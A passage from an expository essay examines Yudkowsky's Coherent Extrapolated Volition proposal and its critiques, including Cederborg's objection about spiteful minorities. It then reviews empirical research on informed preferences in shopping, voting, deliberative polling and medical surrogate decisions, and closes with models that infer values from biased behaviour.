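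Yudkowsky guesses that people would want something like emergency first aid, and then time to grow up. The machine might set a few background rules, similar to laws of nature and simple enough for anyone to learn, and leave individual lives alone. One such rule at present is that everybody grows old, weakens and dies. As people became wiser, their actual votes would come to match their extrapolated wishes, and ordinary voting could take over. He does not think anybody should change their opinions to agree with the machine, which has no moral authority and should "shut up and help".

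Yudkowsky objects to giving the machine a list of good principles, which many people would prefer. He argues that human beings have hundreds of drives, and a machine with ten principles would ignore everything the list left out. It might, for instance, keep people safe but take away their freedom. He also says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be mistaken, and the machine would enforce them for ever. On Arbital, he asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to build a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle.

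Yudkowsky tests his answer on people whose values he detests. He supposes that al-Qaeda terrorists are building the machine and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. Neither side would want the other to write its own morality into the machine, but each could advise the other to extrapolate everyone's volition instead. Yudkowsky follows the advice he would give them. In this way, enemies could agree on a procedure before they know its result. However, his terrorists agree partly because they expect that everyone who knew more would turn to Islam, and they might not keep to the agreement once they learned otherwise.

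Another option is to extrapolate each person separately and give everyone their own wish. Yudkowsky thinks humanity might well end up with this arrangement, but that it would be a mistake to start with it. A collective procedure can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individuals have no way to change the rules for how they affect one another, so any error in those rules would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide what to do about babies. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an ordinary adult. That direction comes from its genes and its parents, so a machine that extrapolated only from the baby's mind might turn it into a very strange super-infant.

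Yudkowsky admits that his design is wrong if libertarians are right that no majority may ever overrule a person. He prefers the design because its mistakes can be corrected later. But they can be corrected only if the majority allows it, and a majority that began by excluding everyone else would have made a choice as permanent as the one he wants to avoid.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge* to review the predicted outcome before the programmers let the machine act. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would answer only yes or no. The judge could not ask for improvements, since anyone who could adjust the outcome would in effect rule the world. On Arbital, he suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing about the outcome beyond that answer.

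Even a good future would probably horrify the judge. If Americans of 1800 could have seen the year 2000, some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but marriages between black and white people would have disgusted even most abolitionists. Judges who stop whatever shocks them would hold the future to the values of the past, but if nobody looks, a programming error that one glance would have revealed could destroy the world. Limiting the judge to a single answer reduces the temptation to meddle but does not help the judge tell moral progress from a terrible mistake.

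In 2004, Yudkowsky had not decided whether a Last Judge was necessary. He thought programmers whose first design failed should allow themselves about three tries, because if they went through sixteen designs looking for one they liked, they would be choosing the future themselves.

### Would people's wishes converge?

Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to disappear under extrapolation, because they depend on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have or would not want counted. He also thinks hatred tends to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their hostile wishes pulled in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everybody, so their wishes add up. But this assumes that the two sides are roughly equal. If a large group hates a small one, or many groups all hate the same one, their hostile wishes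 add up too.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the future is likely to be, gives reasons to doubt that people would converge. Most people now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, what people want them for will matter more. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might be featureless bliss with hardly any preferences, which would appal someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences. People also agree because it is in their interest. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

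The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they take. If they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of their current views is weak evidence about where they would end up. Forethought is also cautious about past moral progress. We judge history by modern values, so it is unsurprising that history seems to have moved towards them. Several great reforms also came about because the victims organised and protested, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

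The comparison works only if people walk in partly random directions. If good arguments draw people towards the same place, a longer walk will bring them closer together. Nobody knows which picture is right, but the answer matters less for some uses of CEV than for others. Forethought asks whether people would agree on a future close to the best possible. It thinks this is a narrow target, and that the most likely way to reach it is some mixture of partial agreement and compromise. It accepts that people with very different values could agree to cure the easy diseases first and then end extreme poverty. Its argument is a strong reason not to expect CEV to design an ideal civilisation, but only a weak reason to doubt that CEV could help with such urgent problems.

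If extrapolation finds no agreement, Yudkowsky insists that the machine must not force an answer. It could try extrapolating a little further, or taking the steps in a different order, and accept the first version that gave a coherent result. If these few attempts failed, it should conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense, and stop safely. On Arbital, he adds that if the machine found no agreement even about being turned into paperclips, he would suspect the definition, because there are obviously some ways to help a crowd, such as giving pizza to those who are starving. But he warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably still have faults that nobody could see.

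Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, raises the more basic doubt that the definition is so loose that it is hard to tell whether the process would ever converge, or whether it could converge on only one result. He would rather start from evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain why humans have the moral intuitions they have and when those intuitions are likely to mislead them. This starting point is more definite, and scientists can test parts of it. But Dearnaley accepts that evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. They give a clear answer against killing everyone, but much less clear answers on many other things. Explaining why people are spiteful also doesn't determine whether a machine should act on their spite.

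### A selfish majority

Extrapolated wishes might converge on something dreadful. Suppose only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The selfish 80% might pass a rule that lets people do anything they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from all future decisions.

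Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility but refuses to rule it out in the design. He replies that anyone who thinks other people are rotten must be comparing them with a better standard. That standard comes from a human mind, and extrapolation is his attempt to find it. This argument shows only that somebody has the standard. He believes most people wish to be better than they are, but he describes his evidence for this as worthless.

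One questioner was uncomfortable with letting a majority decide about rights that people should have regardless of what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky answered that such rights are recorded only in people's minds, so the machine has to ask people to learn about them. He guesses that humanity would choose a bill of rights and say afterwards that nobody should ever have put those rights to a vote, but this offers little reassurance to someone who would lose the vote.

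He later offered more protection. On Arbital, he sets out a check with three stages:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone's wishes. It then extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, who may only accept or reject the result.
2. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power.
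3. The contributors accept or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the machine shuts down.

The second stage is somewhat fair, since people who would disregard everyone else if they could have little reason to complain when others disregard that part of them. But the check gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2004 that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

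Such precautions matter less if most people's extrapolated wishes are good. In the LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, habryka (2026) argues that they probably are, even for rulers who he thinks have done terrible things. In his view, dictators do much of what they do because they must pay off allies and crush rivals to keep power. A ruler who was secure, wiser and better informed would no longer need to do this, and would still have friends, people he loved and a human sense of beauty. He might torture a hated enemy for ever, but is unlikely to want trillions of copies of him to torture. habryka is more than 90% confident that the good would outweigh the harm in Putin's case.

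Several readers disagreed. One thought that many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and get something from it that admiration can't provide. The same reader also suggested that a zealot's wish for sinners to burn could outlast his belief in God, because he has come to think that a just world includes hell. A purely selfish ruler might leave most of the universe empty and keep a small court living at his mercy, so there would be no large happy population to outweigh the suffering. habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe with life.

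He sets a low standard, mainly asking whether such a future would be better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He agrees that extrapolating many people would be better than extrapolating one. Even if he is right about the total, a future could be good on the whole while a few thousand people are tortured forever, which is what the questioner who wanted inalienable rights feared.

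### Whose wishes count?

Someone must first decide whose volition to extrapolate. Arbital recommends including everyone now alive, even babies and tribes who have never heard of AI. These people have no power over the project, but they will have to live in the future it creates, and ignoring them would be nasty. Arbital leaves out the dead because they cannot object, and the living can decide to include them later.

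Animals are also left out, which Tomasik objected to. Arbital's reasoning is that if we ought to care about animals, our extrapolated wishes will include that concern, while the animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Yudkowsky recognises that the programmers could use the same reasoning to extrapolate only themselves, since if they ought to care about other people, their extrapolated wishes would include that concern too. His main reason for including all living humans is therefore practical. "Everyone alive" is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the others.

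A critic who commented on Arbital doubts that giving equal weight to everyone now alive stands out enough for people to settle on it. Others could propose including every creature that the machine can extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. The critic argues that if the aim is to avoid a fight, the natural course is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would instead give researchers, investors and regulators a reason to fight, because they would lose most of their influence. The critic allows that this may not matter to people who want only happy, normal lives, since a superintelligence could make everyone rich, but says it will matter to people with ambitions for the world as a whole.

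Giving everyone's extrapolated volition equal weight seems easier to defend as fair than as a way to prevent conflict, because the people most able to stop the project would give up the most influence.

### What a spiteful one per cent can demand

Giving everyone equal weight also doesn't settle how to combine their wishes. Arbital suggests Bostrom's parliament, this time with a delegate for each person. The delegates bargain, and those who care most about one issue can use most of their influence on it. A small group that cared deeply about animals could then protect them, because few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

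The delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each having an equal chance of deciding everything. No lottery takes place, but the assumption gives small groups something to bargain with. Without it, the narrowest majority could do whatever it liked to everybody else. But the same assumption can lead to disaster, as Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

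Now suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves torture. Left to themselves, their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the machine can devise. The other delegates can prevent this only by agreeing to a lesser punishment. Some invented numbers show why both sides would accept:

| | Good future | Lesser punishment | Worst punishment |
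|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a heretic | 1 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Value to a fanatic | 0 | 5 | 100 |

Heretics value the lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01, so they prefer the lesser punishment, which they value at −50. Fanatics value the lottery at 0.01 × 100 = 1, so they also prefer the lesser punishment, which they value at 5. The parliament therefore votes to torture 99% of humanity, although 99% of its members wanted nobody tortured.

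The threat works only if the punishment is bad enough. If a fraction *p* of people are spiteful and hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worse than nothing for the others whenever

(1 − p) − p × h < 0, that is, h > (1 − p) / p

For 1% of the population, *h* must exceed 99, and Yudkowsky's figure of 100 only just does. For one person in a million, it must exceed 999,999. A smaller group needs a worse hell, and Cederborg points out that the only limit on how bad it can be is what a superintelligence can think up. Ignoring threats would not help, because the fanatics really want the punishment and are not bluffing to get a better deal. The problem does not require a superintelligence, either. One reviewer suggested that it could arise among five people dividing cake and spankings if one of them were a sadist.

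In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky gave up the lottery and also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

As a repair, Cederborg proposes that the machine count a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it. The machine would then discard the fanatics' wish to punish him before the bargaining starts, and they would have nothing to threaten him with. The repair depends on the definition of "concern". A fanatic who thinks that torture will save Steve's soul may claim to be more concerned for him than anyone. Still, almost any ordinary definition would exclude the worst cases.

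In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg extends the objection to every machine that does what a group wants. However the machine combines people's wishes, billions of others decide which preferences about Steve it adopts, and he has almost no say. This objection is weaker than the one about the lottery because it shows only that Steve is at risk, not that he will come to harm. People in democracies run a similar risk and rely on rights to reduce it. But Yudkowsky's design gives people no rights at the start, so Steve would have them only if humanity chose to grant them.

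### Not for a first attempt

Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for the first superintelligence. On Arbital, he suggests first building a machine that carries out limited tasks and using it to get humanity out of immediate danger. A second machine could be given CEV, but only if its builders were extremely confident that they could give it a complicated goal. A machine with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one with a definite job. Even a phrase like "knew more" is so hard to specify that the machine would probably have to understand what people mean by their instructions before anyone could ask it to carry out CEV.

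The machine would also have to predict people without creating them, since a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. Yudkowsky hopes that rougher models would be enough, because it can be easier to predict a population than a person. The machine might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without knowing how any one person would vote. But he worries that a ban on conscious models could bias the results. The machine might be unable to work out what people would think about some moral questions, including which models are conscious.

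For now, he sees CEV mainly as a goal that rival groups could promise one another to pursue later. They can make that promise before anyone knows how to build the machine, while none of them yet knows whose wishes would prevail.

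## Estimates of informed preferences in markets, elections and medicine

Nobody can yet work out what humanity would want if it knew more, but researchers have tried to answer smaller questions of the same kind, such as which aspirin people would buy if they knew as much as a pharmacist. Some compare ordinary people with similar people who know more. This is cheap and can cover millions of choices, but it measures what the better-informed people want, so the researchers have to assume that the two groups differ only in what they know. Others inform people and then ask them again what they want. This measures the preferences of the same people, but a weekend of talks and arguments may affect them in ways other than correcting their beliefs.

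### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own for $1.99. The two products had the same dose, directions and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked how many people would still pay the extra if better informed. They used records of more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011 by 125,114 American households, which scanned the packaged goods they bought. They also asked many of these households to state their occupations and name the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies.

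The average household bought a national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for households in which a pharmacist did most of the shopping. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists choose the brand, since others in the household sometimes shop and stores sometimes run out of the cheaper version. Income does not explain the difference. Richer households buy more national brands, and nurses buy fewer than lawyers, who generally earn more and have spent longer in education.

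Suppose a brand costs *p* dollars more than the store's version. A shopper believes it is worth *v* dollars more to her, but it is really worth *u* dollars more. She buys the brand if *v* is at least *p*. If *u* is less than *p*, she has made a mistake and would gain *p* − *u* by switching. For the aspirin, *p* is $4.30. If she thinks Bayer is worth $5 more and it is really worth $1 more, she buys it and would gain $3.30 by switching.

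Bronnenberg and colleagues infer *u*, which nobody can observe, from what experts buy. They don't assume it is zero, because Bayer might have better packaging or its familiarity might be comforting. Their inference requires *u* to be the same for pharmacists as for everyone else. If pharmacists care less about packaging or familiarity, their purchases don't show that other shoppers are mistaken.

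Some of the evidence supports the assumption. Among shoppers who could name all five ingredients and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation and education made little further difference. Pharmacists' choices therefore seem to reflect their beliefs rather than a taste peculiar to pharmacists. The effect is also mostly confined to products people know about. Health workers are no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar, but chefs buy store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper. Chefs also buy more store-brand headache remedies, which fits the assumption less well. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge carries over, but chefs may also be people who dislike paying for a brand name.

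Experts sometimes still choose the more expensive product. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Across 50 kinds of health product, being a pharmacist or doctor reduced it by about a quarter. If chefs are a fair guide, most people who pay more for branded food would still want it if they were better informed.

Information can also change what a product does for the person who takes it. Suppose the shopper's faith in Bayer makes the tablets relieve her headaches better, so that they are worth $5 more to her. If somebody convinces her that the two products are the same, she loses this benefit and is 70 cents worse off. Researchers have found such placebo effects with branded drugs, and Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot allow for them. This example is another case of the conditional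 fallacy, since the pharmacist's choice is right for someone who no longer has the belief that was helping.

### Telling the shoppers

If shoppers buy brand-name drugs because they don't know that generics are equivalent, telling them should change what they buy. Carrera and Villas-Boas tested this in *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market* (2023). For four weeks, they put labels under the price tags of generic drugs in six Californian supermarkets, with six similar stores for comparison. Some labels stated that the drug had the same active ingredient as the brand and, where the records allowed, that the American drug regulator had approved it or found it equivalent. These labels had no effect on the share of customers who chose the generic.

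Generic sales did rise when other labels gave the price difference as a saving, but not when they gave it as the extra cost of the brand. The clearest result came from labels that reported how many other customers had bought each version, which raised the generic share by 6 percentage points. Carrera and Villas-Boas think that customers were learning about quality rather than conforming, because people mostly take such drugs in private. Customers who had never bought a generic seemed especially responsive.

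Each wording appeared in only one or two stores, and some shoppers may not have read or believed the labels. Still, the plain facts failed, which makes it harder to say what a pharmacist's purchases reveal about other people. Bronnenberg and colleagues accept that their estimate covers every difference in how experts decide, including knowing which facts are relevant and how to use them. Their informed shopper is therefore more like someone who has trained as a pharmacist than someone who has read a label. This hardly matters for aspirin, because there is little reason to think that pharmacy school changes what people want from a painkiller, but it would matter more for a choice between a quiet life and an ambitious one.

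### Sugary drinks and self-control

Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky extended the method in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019) to sugary drinks, which people may buy too much of even when they know the facts. They surveyed households from the same kind of shopping panel, tested their knowledge of nutrition, and asked how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They then estimated how purchases varied with knowledge and self-control among households with similar incomes and tastes. From these estimates, they calculated that the average American household would buy 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks if everyone knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian or nutritionist and had no trouble with self-control.

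The knowledge part of the estimate depends on the same assumption as the pharmacist study, but the assumption is riskier here because people who care a great deal about their health are more likely to learn about nutrition. Allcott and colleagues allow for this by asking people about their tastes and how much they value health, but this works only as far as the answers capture those differences.

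The self-control part of the calculation also assumes that a woman who says she drinks more cola than she should is failing to carry out her own plan. She may instead be repeating what her doctor tells her while thinking that the cola is worth it. The estimate probably does describe something she wants if she has such a plan, but if she is only repeating her doctor's advice, it replaces her own judgement with the doctor's. If the critics of preference purification are right, some people also have no fixed number of colas that they would drink with perfect self-control.

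### A fully informed electorate

In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Bartels describes his 1996 study *Uninformed Votes*, which estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. Using surveys taken after each election, he estimated each voter's informed vote from the votes of well-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then added up the results.

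On average, people's actual choices were about halfway between their estimated informed choices and a coin toss. For instance, if well-informed people like the woman would vote for the challenger 80% of the time, people like her with ordinary knowledge might do so about 65% of the time.

Many political scientists had hoped that such errors would cancel out. Condorcet showed that a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of choosing the better candidate, and their errors are independent, the majority will choose that candidate about 98% of the time. But voters' errors are not independent when millions of them see the same misleading advertisement. Bartels found that the actual result differed from the estimated informed result by an average of three percentage points, which is enough to change a close election. He found strong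 evidence in four of the six elections that the errors had not fully cancelled out. Presidents and parties already in office generally did better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats did slightly better.

Later simulations that also modelled turnout gave less dramatic results. In these, more knowledge mainly brought more people to the polls and strengthened their existing leanings. A few people voted differently, but their changes mostly cancelled out. Estimates of what an informed electorate would do therefore depend considerably on the model's design, and there is no real informed electorate to check them against.

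All these simulations assume that a poorly informed voter, once informed, would vote like the well-informed people who resemble her. But two nurses of the same age, income and religion may differ in more than knowledge. One may follow politics because she cares about it, or perhaps about a single issue that doesn't interest the other. If the second nurse learned everything the first knows, she might still not care about that issue.

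Being well informed about politics in general also doesn't guarantee having the facts right. In 1988, a majority of strong Democrats said in a survey that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, a majority of Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels reports that such errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics, who have learned what their own side would like to be true. Bartels's fully informed voter may therefore still be wrong about the economy.

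Richard Lau and David Redlawsk studied the same elections using a method closer to belief correction. According to Bartels, they took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinion of the candidates' performance as given, and asked which candidate fitted them best. About 70% of voters had chosen that candidate. This method tells us more about what these voters wanted, because it does not rely on anyone else's preferences. But it leaves any mistakes behind their opinions uncorrected. A Democrat who turned against Reagan because she wrongly thought inflation had risen would count as having voted correctly.

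### Informing people and asking again

*Deliberative polling* replaces the simulation with real people. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the best-known cases, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing materials. The voters met in moderated groups of about 13 and never had to vote in front of one another. They privately rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the event. Another 844 voters who did not attend answered the same questions.

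Fishkin and colleagues counted 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, with most Democrats on one side, most Republicans on the other, and at least 15% of each party at the far end of the scale. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer together on 22 of these 26, and significantly so on 19. Some of the changes were large:

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
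|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Continue protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The voters who stayed at home changed very little, so the news that week cannot explain the result. Democrats, who already opposed the proposal, also came to oppose it more strongly, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between the parties narrowed. On the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public spending on infrastructure and renewable energy, both parties became less favourable and the gap grew slightly.

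These are changes in the same people, which is a great advantage over the studies of pharmacists and voters, but it is less clear that information caused them. Fishkin and colleagues note that when organisers have given people the materials without the discussion, opinions have changed little or not at all. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that participants began to see one another as human beings and to develop empathy. A Republican who had met a refugee's daughter might change his rating without learning any fact that was missing from the briefing. Anyone who includes empathy in an idealised preference, or who wants people to have "grown up farther together", will count this as an improvement, but an idealisation that only corrects beliefs would leave some of the change out.

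### Does discussion bring people together?

Fishkin and colleagues chose the 26 proposals because people disagreed about them so extremely, so the proposals are a poor guide to whether informed people agree in general. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed every opinion question in two much larger online polls run with the technology company Meta. In the first, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed rules for virtual worlds, and 6,101 others only answered the surveys. Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of people's answers, which is larger when answers are more spread out.

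Among people who took part in the discussions, disagreement fell on 61% of the 71 questions and rose on 39%. In the comparison group, which had no discussion, it fell on 97%. People seem to give less scattered answers simply because they are answering for the second time. The typical fall was 4.0% with discussion and 6.8% without, so discussion did not add to the agreement overall. Discussion did add to agreement in the second poll, in which 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Disagreement fell on 91% of the questions, and the typical fall was 9.3%, compared with 5.8% without discussion.

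This is mixed evidence on whether better-informed people will converge, as Yudkowsky's proposal requires on at least some matters. A few sessions of discussion are also very far from the extrapolation he has in mind.

Goyal and colleagues also asked whether people changed places. Take any two participants and see whether the one who gave the higher rating before the event also gave the higher rating afterwards. A statistic called Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it:

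τ = (share in the same order) − (share reversed)

In the first poll, the typical value was 0.296 without discussion and 0.248 with it. Since the two shares add up to 1, about 35% of pairs reversed without discussion and about 38% with it. Goyal and colleagues break ties at random, which makes both figures higher. They see the extra reversals as a sign that people were genuinely reconsidering. They may be right, but people whom the discussion left confused would also change places more. Many pairs reversed even when nobody had told people anything, so many people's opinions about the governance of virtual worlds were evidently not very firm to begin with. A change after discussion may therefore not show that a better want has replaced a settled one.

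A third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges, shows that people's opinions after a discussion can depend a lot on who else is in their group. Its 617 participants met in 116 small groups, and Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Groups whose statements were on average half a point more supportive moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 10-point opinion scale, after allowing for members' initial opinions. Participants who had said nothing on the subject also moved, by about 0.6 points. The link was stronger in groups whose members supported their views with examples, but introducing new ideas made no detectable difference.

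Goyal and colleagues do not claim to have shown that discussion caused the changes, since people may have made up their minds from the briefing and then spoken accordingly. But the organisers assigned people to groups at random, so if discussion did change opinions, many participants would have left with a somewhat different informed opinion had they been in another group. This is the problem of path dependence on a small scale. Averaging over many groups gives a reasonable estimate of what a *population* would think after discussion, but it does not show in which group a particular person would reach her real view.

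The new opinions may not last, either. A set of discussion questions for students about America in One Room includes one on why participants "ultimately went back to their old views" (PolicyEd, 2022). If they went back because they forgot what they had learned, their opinions from the weekend are better informed. But if it was because the friendly mood of the weekend wore off, or because they later thought of objections, their old views may be the better estimate of their informed preferences.

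### Predicting what patients would choose

Doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would want, and usually ask a relative. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler measured how well this works in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). They pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and the surrogate who would decide for that patient. In each study, researchers described medical situations to patients who could still answer for themselves, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

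Random guesses would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and even 68% accuracy can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler used this idea in the *patient preference predictor* they proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about treatments and use the results to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age and sex. Like Bartels's simulation, this would give a doctor an estimate of what people who resemble the patient want. The predictor could be more accurate than relatives on average but still be wrong about the patients who are least like everyone else.

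Brian Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, other writings and medical records, so that its predictions would start from evidence about that patient. But most people write very little about treatments such as ventilators, and usually while healthy. Where the patient's writing doesn't cover a decision, the model would have to rely on patterns learned from other people, and a fluent answer in the patient's style might make it hard to tell where that happened.

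More accurate predictions might still not predict *informed* preferences. Shalowitz and colleagues counted a surrogate's prediction as correct if it matched the patient's answer, whether or not the patient understood the question. Suppose a man says he would refuse dialysis because he thinks it would mean living in hospital. His wife knows that he could have it at home and that he would accept it there. If she predicts that he would want dialysis, Shalowitz and colleagues would count her as wrong, even though he would choose it if he knew the facts. A predictor trained to match such answers would learn to repeat his mistake. To find out whether relatives or machines can predict informed preferences, researchers would have to explain the treatments to patients first and then compare the predictions with the patients' answers.

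## Inferring what people value from mistaken behaviour

A helper can't always explain the options and ask people again, and may have only a record of what they did. What people do depends on what they value, what they believe and how well they reason, so the helper has to assume something about two of these to learn the third. Suppose Fred points at box A. If the helper assumes he reasons well and thinks the diamond is in A, she can conclude he wants the diamond. If she assumes he reasons well and wants the diamond, she can conclude he thinks it is in A. And if she knows he wants the diamond but thinks it is in B, he has reasoned badly, or perhaps mixed up the letters.

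Computer scientists call the task of inferring values from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. More observations reduce the effect of random slips, but many real mistakes are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, these methods will treat each cigarette as further evidence that she wants to smoke. False beliefs cause similar errors. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that people who train a robot may be wrong about what it can do. If a man wrongly thinks his robot can carry a full tray of glasses safely, he may tell it to do so. A robot that assumes he knows its limits will then conclude that he doesn't mind broken glasses.

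### Two walks past a doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built these mistakes into a model of how people choose. The chance that a person takes an action *a* depends on its expected value, EU(*a*), calculated from the person's own beliefs:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

The number α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks it.

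The model also allows for temptation. It values a reward *d* steps away at only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. This can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose the steps are days, *k* is 1, and a person can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Now, the $100 feels like $3.23 and the $110 feels like $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, she can have the $100 immediately, while the $110 is still a day away and feels like only $55, so she changes her mind and takes the $100.

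In the main example, Alice sets out for lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian café takes her past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. The chain has another branch nearer to where she started, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would probably have gone there. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −6 one step later, while the café's food is worth nothing at first and 18 one step later. With *k* at 1, her options look like this:

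| | From the start | From the second shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop, 2 steps away | 10/3 − 6/4 = 1.8 | |
| Second doughnut shop, 3 steps away | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | 10 − 6/2 = 7 |
| Vegetarian café, 5 steps away | 18/7 = 2.6 | 18/4 = 4.5 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but she prefers the doughnut once she is at the door. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she does not foresee the change. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows the short route will end in a doughnut, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop. If that route has seven steps, the café is still worth 18/9 = 2 to her at the start, more than either doughnut.

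To infer someone's values, a computer uses the model to test many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and reliability. It multiplies how plausible each combination was beforehand by how likely that combination was to produce the observed walk. Alice's walk suggests that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing that, and gone to the café as her second choice.

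From several walks, the model can infer a preference that counting choices would miss. One walker ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once, and the model assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café. If it had not allowed for temptation, it would have inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café walk as a slip. Once a helper has separated values from beliefs in this way, it can go on to belief correction.

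Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had already seen two walks that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model ranked highest, and both the people and the model ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the walker who had doughnuts twice, and 54% thought this walker preferred the café.

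The closeness of 54% to the model's 59% is weak evidence that the model explains behaviour roughly as people do. The 54% is a share of people, while the 59% is a degree of confidence, and the margin of error on the 54%, seven points either way, includes an even split. The other two experiments are better evidence. People may still be wrong about what a stranger wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

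### Four readings of Fred

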